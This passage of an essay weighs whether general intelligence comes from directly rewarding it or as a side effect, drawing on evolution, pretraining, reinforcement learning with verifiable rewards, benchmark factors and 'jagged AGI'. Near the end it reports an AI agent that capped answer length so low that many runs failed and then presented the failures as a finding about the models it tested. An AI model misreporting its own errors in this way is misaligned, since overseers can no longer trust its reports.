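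Ngo also proposes a thought experiment in which an animal species has as many neurons as humans do, without needing any extra energy, weight or space. Its body stays the same, and only its brain evolves for a hundred million years. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should end up doing science. Ngo expects that most wouldn't, because they live alone, can't handle complex tools, or would soon exploit other animals so well that more intelligence brought no benefit. This prediction is only a guess, but the experiment usefully separates the physical demands of a large brain from its benefits. If Ngo is right, removing those demands would not be enough for most species to develop general intelligence.

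Human ancestors may have needed an unusual combination of large groups, cooked food, long childhoods and dexterous fingers. We can't infer from our existence how lucky that combination was, because of the observation selection effect. Developers can supply some of these ingredients directly. For instance, an AI system can learn language from existing text. Others may be harder. Ngo doubts that simulations can easily reproduce the endless ways hands can use objects.

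One commenter replied that AI researchers were not short of environments, since nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator and many existing games remained unsolved. Ngo answered that the relevant question was whether different environments would have brought researchers much closer to AGI. Ngo asked whether they would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and much better algorithms. However, Ngo agreed with another commenter that the breadth of GPT-3, which had learned from ordinary text, was evidence that the environment mattered less than the post had assumed.

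Developers have since put a lot of work into training environments. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* mostly dismisses the argument that better environments will push AI progress above its existing trend. Progress at Anthropic later sped up, but METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research. Even so, steady improvement in environments may be part of what keeps the trend going.

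### What evolution's failures show

The sceptical inference treats each lineage as a failed attempt at general intelligence. Most weren't attempts. A barnacle with a better brain would have had more tissue to feed and hardly anything to do with it. The expected number of successes is roughly

*N* × *q* × *p*

where *N* is the number of lineages, *q* is the share in which better general problem-solving kept raising fitness, and *p* is the chance that such a lineage got all the way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 lineages had brains complex enough to start from. One success is what we would expect if *q* is 1 in 10,000 and *p* is close to 1. It is also what we would expect if *q* is 1 and *p* is 1 in 10,000. Developers who reward general problem-solving directly are in effect setting *q* to 1, so their prospects depend on *p*. They would be excellent in one case and terrible in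 the other, and the count of successes can't distinguish the two.

Other evidence suggests that *q* was small. Large brains have serious drawbacks, and the chickadees' excellent memory for places didn't come with greater flexibility. Breeding experiments also produced flies that learn faster and guppies with larger brains than natural selection had. So evolution's many failures to produce general intelligence are weak evidence that directly rewarding intelligence would fail. But the experiments covered only the beginning of the path to general intelligence, and *p* depends on the whole path.

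Direct reward works only if the steps along the way also score well. Silver and colleagues themselves say that learning is impossible without intermediate feedback. AlphaZero got no reward until the end of a game, but it played against itself, so its opponent was always about as good as it was. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and gets the same −1 whether they try a promising idea or blunder. Developers can set easier tasks first, but Lehman and Stanley object that nobody knows which tasks are the right stepping stones to an ambitious goal.

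The score must also be hard to earn with narrow tricks. A developer who aims at general intelligence but scores a system on exam answers may get one that is good only at exams. Ngo calls this kind of failure "capabilities misspecification" in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

More variety in training reduces the advantage of task-specific tricks. Suppose that a trick for one task takes 1 unit of search to find, and a general method that solves every task takes 500. With 100 training tasks, a full set of tricks takes 100 units, so the search will probably produce tricks. With 10,000 tasks, the tricks take 10,000 units, 20 times as much as the general method. The argument that varied problems favoured flexible minds in human ancestors follows the same logic.

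Even with varied tasks, a search that keeps only immediate improvements needs useful intermediate steps. If a half-finished general method solves none of 10,000 tasks, the search will go on collecting tricks. If the half-finished method solves some of them, the search can build the rest of the method gradually.

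## What AI training shows about general ability as target and as side effect

Language models are a second case, after human evolution, in which optimising for one thing produced many other abilities. Developers train them in two main stages, first rewarding text prediction and then rewarding problem-solving. General ability here means flexible problem-solving, which researchers measure with test scores.

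### Predicting the next token

In the first stage, pretraining, developers split an enormous collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network reads a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its error is

error = −log₂(probability it gave to the actual next token)

The error is 1 bit if the network gave the right token a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if it gave 1/8. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to reduce such errors over billions or trillions of tokens.

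This objective rewards solving a problem only when the solution helps predict the text. After "17 × 24 =", for example, a network that can multiply will expect "408". Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication, and that learning to multiply raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%. The error on those tokens falls by log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.01), or 6.5 bits, but the average error over all tokens falls by only 0.00065 bits. Training therefore pushes the network weakly but steadily towards arithmetic, rather like the selection that would have been enough to triple the size of the hominin brain.

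OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 how much ability could come from this. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues put a few solved examples of a task before a new question and let the network continue the text, without further training. The largest version added two-digit numbers correctly every time, three-digit numbers about 80% of the time, and five-digit numbers less than 10% of the time. It answered 65% of old SAT analogy questions correctly, compared with 57% for the average college applicant.

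Copying from the training text doesn't explain the arithmetic, because a search of that text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions. Size mattered a great deal, since a version with 13 billion adjustable numbers instead of 175 billion got two-digit sums right only about half the time. Even the largest version did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

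### How far the comparison with a side effect holds

By Sober's definition, GPT-3's arithmetic was partly a target of training, although it looks like a side effect because nobody scored the network on arithmetic during training. Being able to multiply caused the network to predict some tokens better, and training kept the changes that improved prediction. The simulated hominin brain that grew because it brought in food is hard to classify for the same reason. In both cases, the objective didn't include the ability but rewarded its results.

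Pretraining also differs from evolution in two ways that matter more for forecasting. One is that the training text already records intelligent work. It includes multiplications, proofs and legal arguments written by people, so a network that imitates their writing well enough has to reproduce some of their reasoning. Human intelligence evolved without any such record to imitate. The breadth of the models' abilities probably owes a lot to the breadth of the text.

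The other difference is that developers chose the method. GPT-2 could already do a few tasks that nobody had trained it for, and OpenAI made its next model, GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger. If larger models had improved only at spelling, developers would probably have moved on. Gradient descent rewarded prediction, but the people deciding which experiments to continue were looking for general ability. They were like a breeder who notices that good foragers are also clever, and then breeds for foraging to get clever animals.

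So people can get broad ability from an indirect objective, at least when they can see that it's working. This doesn't mean most objectives would work. Training AI systems to win at Go, for example, didn't give them much breadth.

### Training on mathematics and improving at code

The second stage is reinforcement learning. When a program can check the model's solutions, as it often can in mathematics and coding, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Training now targets problem solving, but only on problems that a program can check. Improvement on anything else is what breeders call a correlated response.

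Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured that response. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had finished pretraining, and trained copies of it on 5,000 examples each. One copy practised competition mathematics and earned 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Another answered open-ended chat requests, and a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, scored the replies without seeing any correct answers. A third copy learned to imitate worked solutions in mathematics, with no reinforcement learning. The table gives their scores in per cent:

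| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | Open-ended chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 26.5 |
| Imitating mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 10.1 | 25.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 64.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on chat | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 79.4 |

Practising mathematics raised the coding score by 24 points, although the practice problems included almost no programming. It did nothing for graduate-level science questions, and chat improved much less than it did with chat training. Transfer between subjects was therefore real but incomplete. (The science test offers four options per question, so a score of 10.1 is worse than guessing. The imitating model must often have failed to give a usable answer.)

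The strangest result is in the last row, where a model trained to please people in conversation improved at mathematics almost as much as one trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise good reasoning, which would make this less surprising. They also found that about 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the improvement in mathematics and code. So few prompts can hardly have taught the model to program. Pretraining had probably already given it most of the ability, which several kinds of reward could then bring out.

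Some of the improvement may come from better-formatted answers. On the mathematics test, Yin and colleagues attributed only 1.8 percentage points of the original model's errors to bad formatting, so this can't explain most of the 8-point gain there, but formatting can matter a lot on other tests. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports ordinary mathematics test scores for models trained to find counterexamples to false theorems. One model's score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65%, largely because it began following the required answer format. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems where the format was already right, reinforcement learning raised the score from 83% to 88%, while after imitation alone it was 82%.

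In both studies, what models learned through practice with rewards transferred to other tasks better than what they learned by imitating solutions. But the models were small and their training was brief, while leading developers train far larger models for far longer.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

If reinforcement learning only draws out what a model could already do, its success says little about whether rewarding problem-solving can create the ability to solve problems. Researchers test this by giving the model many tries at each problem, before and after training. If the chance of success on one try is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

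1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once, is a rough measure of what it is capable of solving.

Training can raise first-try accuracy and reduce coverage at the same time. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average first-try accuracy rises from 15.5% to 45%, but its coverage over 256 tries falls from 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that it appeared with several training methods, model families and subjects. Many researchers concluded that RLVR merely "sharpens" a model, making it choose its best existing approaches more often.

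In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model through 13 stages of training. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. At the start, it could already solve 94.5% of the problems at least once in 256 tries, which they take as proof that it had the knowledge before training. They also planted mistakes in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the network's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every stage, so the network's internal representation of mistakes didn't seem to get any clearer.

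This supports sharpening as the main effect, but coverage also rose to 96.9%, which cut the share of problems the model never solved from 5.5% to 3.1%. High initial coverage is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because a model can solve some problems by luck in 256 tries. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing would solve 23% of the problems.

Other experiments found that training can extend a model's reach:

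- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some moved into reach during training while others dropped out, so a falling total can hide real gains. When the researchers trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, coverage over 256 tries rose above the original model's on two difficult tests. Training on problems it already solved could reduce coverage.
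- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared two orders of training. When a model had first studied correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only sharpened it. When reinforcement learning came straight after an early stage of pretraining, the model improved both on the first try and over 32 tries.

Whether training extends the range of problems a model can solve therefore depends a lot on how developers train it. The usual obstacle is a problem that the model never solves in any attempt, because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains, such a problem provides no successful reasoning to reinforce. As the title indicates, the remedy is a curriculum, a planned series of tasks that puts suitable practice first.

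A simple calculation shows why the order of training problems could matter. Suppose a hard problem takes two insights, and the model has each of them, independently, 1% of the time. It then solves the problem about once in 10,000 tries, and probably never in 256. If easier problems each require only one of the insights, practising those first might raise both to 50%, and the model would then solve the hard problem a quarter of the time. Each step only makes an existing behaviour more common, but the model ends up solving a problem it practically couldn't solve before. Breeders rely on the same effect when they repeatedly select the best animals and get descendants outside the original range.

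So the dispute about sharpening is partly about when an ability is so rare that it counts as absent. The experiments show that much of the benefit of short training runs comes from abilities that pretraining had already produced, but they don't show that reinforcement learning can do nothing more. If it couldn't, it would be hard to explain how AI systems have proved long-open conjectures since 2025.

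### A common factor in benchmark scores

If the models' abilities are general, a model that does well on one test should tend to do well on others, as people do. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac checked this in a 2024 paper in *Intelligence*, using the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The scores correlated positively, and a general factor accounted for much of the pattern. In an earlier analysis of 1,232 models, Ilić attributed 85% of the variation in scores to one factor, about twice the share that the general factor, *g*, typically explains in people.

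That figure doesn't mean that language models are twice as general as people. If a psychologist tested children aged 3 to 15 together, one factor would explain most of the variation, because the older children would do better at everything. Language models also vary enormously in size, and the larger ones were usually trained on more text. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models had higher general scores, though with diminishing returns. Many public models are also modified copies of the same few originals, so 591 models provide far fewer than 591 independent cases.

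Leaked test questions could add to the correlation. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have found material from many widely used benchmarks in training data. A model that had seen the questions for several tests would do well on all of them without being generally able. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned.

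Epoch AI makes practical use of the correlation. Its capabilities index gives each model one number for ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This lets Epoch AI compare models that took different tests. The formula assumes a single kind of ability, however, and a good fit for most benchmarks can hide differences between subjects.

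Those differences are modest among the best models. Lee calculated the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering and 164 overall. But Mantell and Stewart (2026) give Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, so a gap of two or three points is about as large as the difference between two published scores for the same model.

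The common factor is good evidence that whatever improves models tends to improve them at many things. It is much weaker evidence that any of them has a single general mechanism, for the same reasons that *g* is hard to interpret in mice and chimpanzees.

### Easy pictures and real work

Benchmarks also miss some kinds of failure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

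Part of that fall is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent questions all right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The pattern of the failures is more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. One plausible reason is that people seldom write down what they can see at a glance, so models learn little about it from text. In animals, by contrast, selection worked on vision for hundreds of millions of years before humans developed algebra.

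In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on 11 tasks from the work of Epoch AI's own employees, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and every piece of work would have needed revision. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. However, Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time.

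Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that all six newer models in a later test also fell short of the employees' standard, even the two that lead Epoch AI's index, so the index doesn't measure something that matters for this work. But the standard is high. Most people couldn't do these jobs without training either, and that doesn't show that they lack general intelligence.

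Success also varies within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that they succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. These rates don't measure uneven ability alone, because people probably find the second job harder too and researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment. The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, though AI helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

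Whether such systems count as AGI depends on how many gaps the definition allows. The management scholar Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition and calls it "Jagged AGI". He thinks the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors.

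"Jagged" seems a fair description of today's models, and it fits people too, as their uneven results on the Wason selection task show. General intelligence has always been a matter of degree. The models' abilities roughly follow their training. They are strongest where text is plentiful and a program can check the answers, and weaker at visual tasks and at judgments that are hard to score. This looks more like many overlapping abilities than a single one that arrives complete, and human intelligence most likely evolved that way too.

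### What human data contributes

Reinforcement learning works on these models because pretraining already lets them solve problems some of the time. Without pretraining, they would almost never earn a reward. Suppose a solution is 200 tokens long and there are 50,000 possible tokens. That allows about 10⁹⁴⁰ sequences, so even if 10³⁰⁰ of them were correct, a network choosing tokens at random would succeed about once in 10⁶⁴⁰ attempts. A pretrained model with a 1% success rate on the same problem would earn a reward about once in 100 attempts.

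Evolution did not require such a leap, because natural selection favoured many smaller improvements. To train an AI without human data, engineers would likewise have to start with tasks so easy that random behaviour sometimes succeeds. AlphaZero could start from random play because it played against itself, but nobody has found a comparable series of tasks that leads from random behaviour to science.

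Language models can't show whether such a series exists, because they start from human text. Their success is strong evidence about what developers can build with human data, but hardly any evidence about how likely evolution was to produce general intelligence. Developers who want AGI may not need to know, if human data and checkable tasks are enough to build it.
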